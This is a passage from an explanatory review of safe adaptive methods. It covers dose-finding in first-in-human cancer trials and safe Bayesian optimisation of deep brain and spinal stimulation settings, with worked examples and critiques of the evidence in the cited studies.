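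Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the system with 15 doctors on the records of 40 patients, using an expert panel's doses as the standard. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors. This comparison measures agreement with experts and doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

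The team then used the system to treat 16 patients. Their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia or a dangerous build-up of acids from high blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar often improves in hospital when staff adjust insulin as usual, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

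## Finding a safe dose in first-in-human cancer trials

For decades, cancer researchers have had to find safe doses in trials of a few dozen people, without a simulator like the one for type 1 diabetes. A *phase I trial* is the first test of a treatment in people. For many diseases, the participants are healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are often too harmful to give to healthy people, so the participants are patients, many of whom have no other treatment options left.

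The harm that matters most in these trials is a *dose-limiting toxicity*, a side effect that doctors consider unacceptably severe. Researchers look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which a chosen share of patients, called the target, would have such a toxicity. The target is usually between 20% and 35%, far above what anyone would accept for a milder disease. Finding this dose is a bandit problem in which the best action is the dose whose toxicity rate is closest to the target.

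A dose can also be too low to help. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 phase I cancer trials with 11,935 participants, in which 10.6% of the patients assessed for a response had one. Patients who receive a very weak dose are much less likely than that to respond.

### The 3+3 rule

Most trials use a rule called 3+3, which needs no statistics. Doctors give the lowest dose to three patients. If none has a serious toxicity, the next three patients receive the next higher dose. If one of the three has a toxicity, three more patients receive the same dose, and doctors raise the dose only if none of these three has a toxicity. Once two patients at the same dose have had a toxicity, the trial ends and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

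If a dose has a true toxicity rate of p, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term covers three patients without toxicity, and the second covers one toxicity in the first three patients and none in the next three. If the toxicity rate is 20%, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 71%, so 29% of trials that reach this fairly mild dose stop there and recommend a lower one. If the rate is 50%, the chance is 17%, so about one in six trials that reach a dose that seriously harms half of patients go on to a higher one.

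Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, object that the rule has no explicit target and uses only the results at the current dose. Results from six patients give little information on their own. If one patient has a toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64%.

### The continual reassessment method

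The *continual reassessment method* (CRM), proposed in 1990, uses every patient's result to estimate the toxicity of every dose. It starts from doctors' best guesses of the toxicity rate at each dose, which they write down before the trial using animal studies, earlier trials or experience with similar drugs.

A simple model then allows all the guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If gᵢ is the guess for dose i, the model sets the true rate at

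pᵢ = gᵢᵃ,

where a is a single unknown number. If a is 1, the guesses are right. If a is ½, a guess of 10% becomes a true rate of 32%, and every other dose is also more toxic than the doctors thought. If a is 2, the 10% becomes 1%. The rate always rises with the dose, whatever the value of a.

The doctors' uncertainty about their guesses is expressed as a prior for a. After each group of patients, Bayes' rule gives

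new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × probability of the observed results if a is true.

For each patient, the second factor contains gᵢᵃ if the patient had a toxicity and 1 − gᵢᵃ if not. The next group receives the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target. A more cautious version considers only doses whose estimated rate does not exceed the target.

Most trials add safety rules to this calculation. The first patients often receive a dose below the one the doctors expect to be best. Many trials forbid skipping an untested dose when raising the dose, and some forbid raising it straight after a toxicity. Regulators may also require doctors to observe the first patient in a group before treating the others, so that fewer people are exposed if the drug is dangerous. Wheeler and colleagues link such precautions to two disastrous phase I trials, of the drugs TGN1412 and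 BIA 10-2474.

The trial ends when it reaches its planned size or meets a stopping rule. For example, it may stop when there is at least a 90% chance that the next few patients would all receive the same dose, or at least a 90% chance that even the lowest dose is too toxic.

### An update with six patients

Lévy and colleagues' leukaemia trial, *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, tested five doses with a target toxicity rate of 33%. The doctors guessed that the doses would have toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a can take only three values.

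| Doctors' guesses | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Probability at the start | After 3 patients | After 6 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (a = ½) | 22% | 32% | 39% | 57% | 71% | 25% | 15% | 32% |
| Right (a = 1) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| Too high (a = 2) | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 11% | 25% | 25% | 31% | 4% |

Three patients receive dose 1 and none has a toxicity. The chance of this is 0.78³ = 0.47 if the guesses are too low, 0.95³ = 0.86 if they are right and 0.99 if they are too high. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.117, 0.429 and 0.248, which add up to 0.794. Dividing each by the total gives new probabilities of 15%, 54% and 31%.

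The estimated rate for each dose is the average over the three rows, weighted by these probabilities. For dose 4 it is 0.15 × 57% + 0.54 × 33% + 0.31 × 11%, or about 30%. The estimates for the five doses are 6%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 45%, so the method recommends dose 4, although nobody has yet taken dose 2 or 3. Doses can't be skipped, so the next group receives dose 2.

One of the three patients at dose 2 now has a toxicity. The chance of exactly one in three is 3p(1 − p)², which is 0.44, 0.24 and 0.03 in the three rows. Multiplying and dividing as before gives the rows probabilities of 32%, 64% and 4%, and the estimated toxicity risks at the five doses rise to 10%, 16%, 22%, 40% and 55%. Dose 4 is still closest to the target of 33%, so a trial that only forbids skipping doses would go to dose 3. A trial that also forbids an increase after a toxicity would stay at dose 2, as would the 3+3 design.

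Something similar happened in the real trial, which used a different one-parameter curve and a continuous prior. After three patients at the lowest dose had no toxicity, the model recommended the highest dose, which was 12 times as large. The doctors refused and gave the third dose level instead, which still skipped one level. One of the three patients at that level had a toxicity, and the trial moved to the fourth level.

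The trial stopped after 18 patients because three more would have changed the estimated toxicity rate at the chosen dose by no more than 5%. Four of the 12 patients who received the fourth dose level had a toxicity, which matches the 33% target, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that the 3+3 design would have treated nine patients below this dose instead of six, and at most six patients at this dose instead of 12.

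Doctors can also override the method in the other direction. In a trial of the drug rViscumin, patient 26 had a serious toxicity. The safety committee then decided that an earlier patient's toxicity no longer counted because it had resolved within a day, and gave patient 27 a higher dose. The committee may have been right, but it made the decision after seeing how the results affected the dose.

### A limit on the chance of an overdose

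The basic CRM treats errors in either direction alike. If the target is 33%, a dose estimated at 40% is preferable to one estimated at 22%, though the first is more likely to injure the patient. *Escalation with overdose control* instead limits the probability of giving too much. It chooses the highest dose for which

probability that the toxicity rate exceeds the target ≤ limit,

with 25% as a common limit.

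In the worked example, dose 3 exceeds the 33% target only if the doctors' guesses were too low. After six patients, the probability that they were too low is 32%, so a 25% limit rules out dose 3. Dose 2 stays below the target in all three rows, so the next patients receive it.

This limit depends on the prior. Suppose the doctors had been 90% sure of their guesses and had given each alternative 5%. After the same six patients, the probability that the guesses were too low would be 5%, and the rule would allow dose 3. If the guesses were too low, 39% of patients at that dose would have a serious toxicity. Overdose control therefore protects patients from experts' errors only if the prior gives enough probability to the experts being wrong.

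Some trials raise the limit on overdose risk as data accumulate. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, warn that some of these methods can recommend incoherent escalation, meaning a higher dose immediately after a patient has been harmed. This can happen when raising the limit increases the recommended dose by more than the new evidence of harm reduces it.

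Designers often combine several protections. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of two drugs given together, in which the probability that the toxicity rate exceeds 35% must stay below a set limit. Investigators may change only one drug or the schedule at a time, may at most double the dose of the new drug, and may not increase the dose of either drug after a toxicity in the current group. The last two rules limit dose increases even if the statistical model is wrong.

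### What bandit theory adds

Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, explicitly treat the search for a safe dose as a bandit problem. They choose Thompson sampling because upper-confidence-bound rules rely on optimistic estimates of reward, and it is not obvious what an optimistic estimate would be when the goal is to be close to a target toxicity rate. For each patient, their method randomly draws a plausible toxicity rate for every dose and assigns the dose whose drawn rate is closest to the target.

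In the simplest version, each dose has its own flat prior and results at one dose reveal nothing about the others. For this version they prove that the expected number of patients given a particular wrong dose is at most about

ln n / kl(p, q) + a constant,

where n is the number of patients, p is the toxicity rate of the wrong dose and q is, in the simplest case, the rate of the best dose. The function kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. They also prove that, as n grows, no design that performs well for all possible toxicity rates can do better.

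The bound is too loose to rule anything out at the size of a real trial. Suppose the best dose has a rate of 30%, the wrong dose has 45% and the trial has 36 patients. Since ln 36 is 3.58 and kl is 0.05, the first term allows 72 patients to receive the wrong dose, twice as many as are in the trial. This term exceeds the number of patients until the trial has about 90, and the constant may be large. Aziz and colleagues call the resulting limit on the chance of choosing the wrong dose "not very informative".

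Another bandit algorithm, *Sequential Halving*, has a stronger guarantee, with a chance of error that falls exponentially as patients are added. It gives each remaining dose to the same number of patients, drops the worse half of the doses and repeats. With six doses and 36 patients, it would begin by giving each dose, including the most toxic, to two patients. Aziz and colleagues call this highly unethical. The guarantee would not help a small trial either. If the six doses had true toxicity rates of 5%, 12%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 50%, the bound on the chance of error would stay above 100% until the trial had about 8,700 patients.

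Aziz and colleagues therefore recommend a version of Thompson sampling that has no such proof but uses more knowledge. Like the CRM, it starts from doctors' guesses and assumes that toxicity rises with dose. It can choose only a dose already tested or the next one up, and it excludes any dose with more than an 80% chance of being more toxic than the best dose.

### When the doctors' guess is wrong

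Aziz and colleagues simulated trials with 36 patients, six doses and a target of 30% to see how much the initial guess matters. The doctors' guesses were always 6%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, while the true rates varied. The table compares three of their nine cases. Their simulated 3+3 trials raised the dose more readily than the standard rule allows, so the 3+3 figures here come from the formula given earlier. On average, 3+3 would use only 15, 11 and 20 patients in the three cases.

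| True toxicity rates, doses 1 to 6 | Design | Trials choosing the best dose | Trials choosing a more toxic dose | Patients treated above the best dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses about right: 5, 12, 15, 30, 45, 50% (best: dose 4) | 3+3 | 26% | 8% | 12% |
| | CRM | 54% | 28% | 29% |
| | Thompson sampling, restricted | 44% | 39% | 16% |
| | Thompson sampling, flat priors | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Guesses too low: 10, 25, 40, 50, 65, 75% (best: dose 2) | 3+3 | 38% | 17% | 29% |
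| | CRM | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| | Thompson sampling, restricted | 51% | 46% | 30% |
| | Thompson sampling, flat priors | 33% | 43% | 58% |
| Guesses too high: 1, 3, 7, 11, 15, 30% (best: dose 6) | 3+3 | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRM | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| | Thompson sampling, restricted | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| | Thompson sampling, flat priors | 19% | 0% | 0% |

When the doctors' guesses about toxicity were too low, the trial results corrected them only partly. The doctors expected dose 4 to be best, but its true toxicity rate was 50%. The CRM recommended dose 4 in only 6.5% of trials, but it recommended dose 3, with a true rate of 40%, in 39% of them. Under the CRM, 44% of patients received more than the best dose. A restricted version of Thompson sampling reduced that share to 30% and chose the best dose about as often as the CRM.

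When the guesses were too high, the CRM found the best dose in about three-quarters of trials but gave more than half of its patients a weaker one.

Flat priors don't depend on the doctors' guesses, but they also leave out the knowledge that higher doses are more toxic. With 36 patients, the version with the mathematical guarantee chose the right dose little more often than random selection would have in two of the three cases. With so few patients, a prior based on partly wrong guesses can be more useful than a flat one.

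The model can get the curve's shape wrong as well as its level. The one-parameter model raises or lowers all the estimated toxicity rates together, so good results at low doses always make high doses look safer. If toxicity rises abruptly between doses 3 and 4, nothing observed at the first three doses will reveal it. Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating such cases before the trial. A second parameter makes the curve more flexible but takes more patients to estimate.

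### The case for 3+3

Model-based designs have spread slowly. Reviews cited by Wheeler and colleagues found them in 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006, and 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014. One reason is a shortage of expertise. Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, also blame a lack of reliable, easy-to-use software and offer a free web application.

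The old 3+3 rule also has reasonable arguments in its favor. Anyone on the ward can check it, it does not depend on a prior, and a mistaken model cannot send a patient to a high dose. In the table, it also puts a smaller share of patients above the best dose. With good guesses, the CRM treated about ten of its 36 patients above that dose, whereas 3+3 would expose about two of 15. When the guesses were too low, the figures were about 16 of 36 for the CRM and three of 11 for 3+3.

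Much of this caution comes from stopping early at a weak dose. In the first case in the table, 63% of 3+3 trials would recommend a dose below the best one. Later trials might then conclude that a useful drug does not work, or treat hundreds of patients with too little of it. The phase I trial's toxicity figures do not include the patients harmed in this way, because they were not in that trial.

Statisticians can also make a model-based design easier to check by listing, before the trial, the dose that would follow every possible set of results. Each group of three patients can have from zero to three toxicities, so three groups give 64 possible sequences, which doctors can read through and challenge. If the design would keep raising the dose after worrying results, the team can change the prior or the rules before anyone is treated.

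*Interval designs* reduce dosing decisions to a printed table. In *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, which uses a target toxicity rate of 30%, doctors raise the dose if three patients have no toxicities, keep it the same if there is one and lower it if there are two. With six patients, they raise it for one toxicity, keep it the same for two and lower it for three. The hybrid design adds a dose-toxicity model to these rules. *Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2022) combines an interval design with Thompson sampling, and reports that such trials often have about 20 to 40 patients.

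### A safety constraint on the average

Finding the most toxic dose that patients can tolerate makes sense if more of a drug always works better. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, drop that assumption and measure benefit separately. Their algorithm, SEEDA, aims to

maximise E[Σ Xₜ] subject to Pr(average of Yₜ ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

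where Xₜ is 1 if treatment works for patient t, Yₜ is 1 if that patient has a serious toxicity, θ is the toxicity limit and δ is the accepted chance of breaking it. Because the limit applies only to the trial's average, very mild doses can offset dangerous ones.

SEEDA uses the same kind of one-parameter curve as the CRM. Before each decision it keeps every dose for which

g^(estimated a + margin) ≤ θ,

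then uses an upper-confidence-bound rule to pick the one that looks most effective. The margin shrinks as results accumulate. Because a larger a means less toxicity, adding the margin gives each dose the benefit of the doubt. If the estimate of a is 1, the margin is 1 and the limit is 35%, a dose with an expected toxicity of 50% counts as 0.5² = 25% and remains available.

Shen and colleagues describe the doses that SEEDA has not excluded as safe with high confidence, but they prove only that it is unlikely to exclude a safe dose and, once there are enough patients, likely to exclude an unsafe one. Overdose control instead requires evidence that a dose is safe before allowing it. SEEDA also begins by trying every dose once, including the most toxic, which a first-in-human trial could hardly allow.

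The theory shows that the expected number of patients given unsafe doses stays below a fixed bound however long the trial runs, but this bound can exceed the number of patients in the trial. One part of the bound is the number of unsafe doses divided by 2ε², where ε is a constant chosen in the proof. With two unsafe doses and ε = 0.1, this part alone is 100 patients. A larger ε reduces this part but increases the other.

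One set of simulated trials, each with up to 300 groups of three patients, tested six doses with toxicity rates of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%. Doses 3 to 6 each worked for 60% of patients. SEEDA recommended dose 3 or 4 in 95% of trials and gave 17% of patients a dose with a toxicity rate above the 35% limit. The CRM gave 63% of patients such a dose, and a version of the CRM that limited the chance of overdosing to 25% gave one to 36%.

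Much of the difference comes from the methods' different objectives. The CRM selects the dose with the rate closest to 35%, and 45% is closer than 20%, so the fifth dose was the correct choice by that criterion. The comparison with 3+3 is less useful because Shen and colleagues report that 3+3 recommended one of the two unsafe doses in 68% of trials, but the formula gives 13% for the standard rule.

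### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

Regulators have also moved away from the maximum tolerated dose. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that the old approach came from chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually had a stronger effect and patients had few alternatives. Many newer drugs act on a specific molecule in the cancer. Once the drug has blocked that molecule, a higher dose may add side effects without adding benefit.

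Patients may also take these drugs for months or years, but dose-finding trials usually count severe toxicities over a short period. Diarrhoea that is tolerable for three weeks can make someone give up an effective drug after six months. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) partly accounts for milder harm by modifying overdose control to raise the dose more slowly after a moderate toxicity than after a mild one.

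When dose-finding stops too soon, patients can end up taking a drug while its dose is still in question. The FDA granted the lung cancer drug sotorasib accelerated approval in 2021 at 960 mg a day, but required a randomised trial against 240 mg when patients were already taking the higher dose, as The Cancer Letter's *Ignore at your own risk* (2023) reports. The 2024 guidance asks companies to compare doses before approval, preferably in a randomised trial. It came out of Project Optimus, an FDA programme whose mission is to reform how cancer drugs are dosed, according to Shah's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*.

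The guidance also suggests adding patients to doses that earlier groups tolerated, and says companies should specify in advance what they will do if there is too much toxicity. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can halt a trial whose doses are not adequately justified.

These comparisons need not be large enough to prove that one dose is better, and most will not be. If two groups of 40 patients receive different doses and 30% of each group responds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response rates extends about 20 percentage points on either side of zero. A trial of this size can show that the lower dose is much easier to tolerate, but it could miss a substantial loss of benefit.

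Algorithms face the same shortage of data when they look for the lowest dose that gives the full benefit. Aziz and colleagues simulated trials of 60 patients, using the same six toxicity and response rates as in the SEEDA test. Their restricted Thompson sampling chose dose 3, the mildest of the fully effective doses, in 59% of trials and gave 8% of patients a dose above the toxicity limit. An existing design that also used both toxicity and response results chose dose 3 in 55% of trials and gave 15% of patients a dose above the limit. In another case, only the fifth and sixth doses were fully effective, and the sixth was too toxic. Restricted Thompson sampling, which explored the higher doses less, found the fifth dose in 38% of trials, compared with 50% for the existing design.

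In November 2026 the FDA published *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*, a draft guidance for trials of drugs that few or no people have taken. The draft covers who can enrol, how doses should rise, what patients should be told and which samples to collect, and is open for comment until 11 January 2027, according to The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026).

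## Electrical stimulation therapy that tries only settings believed safe

An electrical stimulator can change its settings in moments, so one patient can try hundreds of settings, whereas a cancer trial must find a safe dose from a few results per patient group. In *deep brain stimulation*, implanted electrodes send pulses into the brain, usually to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. *Epidural stimulation* sends pulses to the spinal cord and can help some paralysed people regain movement.

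Clinicians choose which contacts on the electrode carry current and set the strength, frequency and length of the pulses. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review, puts the number of possible configurations of newer electrodes at 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰. Testing a setting takes the patient's time, and some settings do harm. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure or disturb movement and thinking.

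Doctors therefore start with a low current. In the memory experiments reported in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, researchers began at 0.5 milliamps (mA) and raised the current in 0.5 mA steps while a neurologist watched for abnormal bursts of brain activity. They went no higher than 1.5 mA for electrodes deep in the brain and 3.5 mA for those on its surface. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, automates this kind of cautious search.

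### Predicting an untested setting

An algorithm that has tried only 1.0 mA must predict the effect of 1.5 mA, and estimate how wrong that prediction could be, before allowing that setting. SafeOpt gets both the prediction and the estimate from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves.

Suppose a patient rates each amplitude from 0 (unbearable) to 10 (very good), and f(x) is the average rating at amplitude x. Before any test, the Gaussian process gives f(x) the same normal distribution at every amplitude, here with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. It also assumes that similar amplitudes have similar ratings. The *kernel* expresses this as a covariance, and a common choice is

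k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2r²),

where s is the standard deviation and r is the *length scale*, which sets how quickly the similarity fades. If r is 1 mA, the correlation is 0.88 between settings 0.5 mA apart and 0.14 between settings 2 mA apart.

After one test at x₁ with rating y, the prediction and its variance at any amplitude x are

μ(x) = m + (y − m) × k(x, x₁) / (s² + v)

σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + v),

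where m is the starting mean and v is the variance of the noise in a single rating. Near the tested amplitude, the prediction moves towards the result and the uncertainty shrinks. Far away, both stay close to their starting values. With more tests, the same calculation uses matrices.

The starting mean could reflect doctors' expectations, as toxicity guesses do in dose-finding trials, but few researchers use it this way. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviewed 110 papers on tuning real hardware, and only three reported a starting mean other than a constant.

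### One round of SafeOpt

Suppose the stimulator offers 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 mA, and an average rating below 4 counts as unsafe. SafeOpt allows a setting only if a pessimistic estimate of its rating, the lower confidence bound μ(x) − βσ(x), is at least 4. Many researchers set the multiplier β to 2. Before any test, μ is 5 and σ is 2 at every amplitude, so the bound is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1 and no setting qualifies. The search therefore needs a *safe seed*, at least one setting that doctors already know to be safe, which here is 1.0 mA.

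The patient tries 1.0 mA and rates it 8. If single ratings have a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction there becomes 7.8 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and the lower bound is 6.9. SafeOpt then uses a limit L on how fast the average rating can change. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if, for some setting x already in it,

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ 4.

With L at 4 points per mA, the calculation for 1.5 mA gives 6.9 − 2 = 4.9, so that setting joins the safe set. For 2.0 mA it gives 6.9 − 4 = 2.9, so that setting stays forbidden.

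SafeOpt now chooses between the two safe settings. A setting qualifies for testing if a good result there could enlarge the safe set, or if it might be the best safe setting, meaning that its upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound. Of the settings that qualify, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Both amplitudes qualify, and the interval is wider at 1.5 mA (5.4 to 9.6) than at 1.0 mA (6.9 to 8.8), so the patient tries 1.5 mA next.

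If she rates it 7, the lower bound there becomes 6.2. Since 6.2 − 2 = 4.2, the safe set grows to include 2.0 mA. If she rates it 5.5, the lower bound is only 5.0, and 2.0 mA stays forbidden.

Later versions include StageOpt, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It first enlarges the safe set and only then looks for the best setting inside it. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) begins with random tests inside a known safe set. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, use separate functions for safety and performance. Stimulation often needs this, because the current that relieves tremor most may also cause pain.

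### What the guarantee covers

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of keeping every test in the run safe. Given enough tests, it also comes close to the best setting it can reach from the seed. *GoSafe* (2021) points out that this may not be the best setting overall. If 2.0 and 2.5 mA are painful but 3.0 mA works well, a search that starts at 1.0 mA will never find 3.0 mA.

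The safety guarantee holds from the first test, but the guarantee of finding the reachable settings can take a very large number of tests to apply. Sui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of tests in the expansion stage, which works the same way in SafeOpt and StageOpt. If three of the five amplitudes in the example are safe and the permitted error is half a rating point, this bound is at least 4,000 tests, even with β at 2. Real searches usually finish much sooner, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

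The guarantee requires the seed to be safe, the noise to have a known bound, and the kernel to suit the patient's response. It also requires two numbers that describe how sharply the response can change, which are the hardest to supply. The function f must also stay the same throughout. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a patient's condition and response do not improve over time, although improvement is the purpose of rehabilitation. The calculation would also omit a side effect that appears only hours later, because the rating would not include it.

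### Tests in patients and rats

Sui and colleagues tried StageOpt on one patient whose arms and legs were paralysed, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose which of the electrode's 32 channels to use, and the team measured benefit from the patient's comparisons between patterns. They searched frequency and strength separately from the channels, trying every combination of the two within a narrow range.

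StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found all the safe ones after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its choices clearly outperformed the physicians' best pattern. There was no comparison patient to rule out the possibility that ten weeks of practice contributed to this result. By the formula behind the rule of three, seeing no harm in one patient is compatible with harm in up to 95% of patients.

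A larger study, *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, included nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake. A smartwatch measured the tremor, and an algorithm chose the next setting without a clinician. The algorithm tested an average of 15.1 settings when a clinician had fixed the maximum strength beforehand, and 17.7 when it had to find the tolerable range itself.

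The best automated settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' existing ones, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the system is efficient and safe. With 15 patients, only a large difference would be detectable, and even if no patient was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 18%.

*SAFE-OPT* (2024) describes an experiment on rats. Strong stimulation made them worse at a spatial memory task, and the harmful strength varied from rat to rat. The researchers tuned their algorithm in a simulation built from a first group of rats, then used it on new ones. The algorithm found a high amplitude that did not impair performance on the task, and it never exceeded an animal's safety threshold during the search. It needed about as many tests as a search without safety limits. Doctors starting with a new kind of implant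 would not have such a simulation for tuning the algorithm.

These methods reach a practical limit when there are many settings. SafeOpt checks a grid of combinations, and six settings with 20 values each give 64 million of them. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, compress the settings into fewer dimensions and search near the best safe result so far. They also relax the safety requirement, so that each test need only be safe with a chosen probability. Over a long run, at least one unsafe test can then become almost certain. If the required probability is below 50%, their method uses the *upper* confidence bound to assess safety and allows settings that are probably unsafe. They have used the algorithm to control human movement through nerve stimulation, but such a low requirement would be hard to justify where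 a mistake could cause a seizure.

Clinicians still set spinal stimulators largely by trial and error, according to a recent review, *Spinal Cord‐Computer Interface for Motor Recovery After Spinal Cord Injury*. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* reports that the landmark human demonstrations of self-adjusting spinal stimulators had one to three participants each, and that the stimulators' own effect cannot be isolated because participants also underwent months of rehabilitation at the same time.

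### A safety margin that nobody can calculate

The multiplier β determines how much safety the lower bound provides. For the guarantee to hold, it must be at least

β = B + a term for noise,

where B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f. The norm is a single number that grows with the height and roughness of a curve, as the chosen kernel measures them. In the amplitude example, a curve that falls by two points between neighbouring settings has a norm of at least 2.1, and more bumps elsewhere would raise it.

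Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that nobody knows how to work out such a limit for a real system. A doctor may have an idea of how quickly pain increases with current, but not of the norm of a pain curve. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no implementation that used a theoretically valid multiplier. Researchers instead picked a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee.

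The example shows the reason for picking a small constant. For 95% confidence, the noise term alone is about 3 after one test, so the multiplier of 2 was too small whatever the norm. If the norm could be as high as 10, the multiplier β would have to be about 13. The patient would then have to test 1.0 mA twelve times, with an average rating of 8, before SafeOpt allowed 1.5 mA.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences on 100 artificial curves, each with a norm of 10. They ran each version 10,000 times per curve, with 20 tests per run. The last column shows where the final choice's value fell between the safety threshold and the curve's true maximum.

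| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst curve | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm limit (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

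The versions with a norm limit aimed to keep the chance of any unsafe test below 1%. When the limit was set too low, the average over all curves still met that target, but for one curve the chance was more than 13 times the target. A patient has only one response curve, and a doctor can't tell in advance whether it is a high-risk one. Doubling the correct limit as a precaution avoided unsafe tests but left most runs unable to start. A wrong kernel can also cause unsafe tests. Fiedler and colleagues found them when the assumed length scale was four times the true one.

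### Replacing the norm with something doctors can judge

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to test, but no longer to decide what is safe. A new setting joins the safe set only if

observed rating − largest possible noise − L × distance ≥ threshold.

If noise can never exceed one point, a rating of 8 at 1.0 mA allows 1.5 mA, because 8 − 1 − 2 = 5. A rating of 7 at 1.5 mA is then just enough to allow 2.0 mA, because 7 − 1 − 2 = 4. If L and the noise limit are correct, every test is certain to be safe. A poor kernel or multiplier can only slow the search.

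LoSBO's perfect record in the table depends on knowledge a clinic would not have, because the researchers calculated L from the true curve and added 10%. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that engineers can derive L from physics or detailed simulations. That is plausible for a motor, but much less so for one patient's pain. If her average rating falls from 7 at 1.5 mA to 2 at 2.0 mA, the slope is 10 points per mA instead of 4, and LoSBO gives her the painful setting just as SafeOpt did.

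*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the missing number, a norm, from data during the search. It lets the estimate differ between regions, so that sharp changes in one region do not make the search too cautious everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and tests the algorithm in physics simulators and on a real pendulum that a controller had to keep upright.

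Estimating L makes the assumption less arbitrary but cannot remove it. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimates of L where strict safety is required, because the tests that provide the data must already be safe. As with drug doses, results at safe settings also cannot rule out a sudden change just beyond them. SafeOpt tests settings that could extend the safe set, often those at its edge, where a wrong estimate does the most harm.

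Two newer methods calculate the confidence intervals differently but still need a safe seed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticises the habit of fixing β and proves safety with intervals that suit different kinds of noise. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves a separate guarantee for each round.

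### Straight lines, and limits on actual harm

A *stagewise-safe linear bandit* assumes that expected harm is a weighted sum of known features, which is a stronger assumption than smoothness. The algorithm must keep expected harm below a limit at every decision, with high probability. It estimates the weights by regression and keeps every set of weights that fits the data well enough. It then judges each option by the highest harm and the highest benefit that any of these sets predicts.

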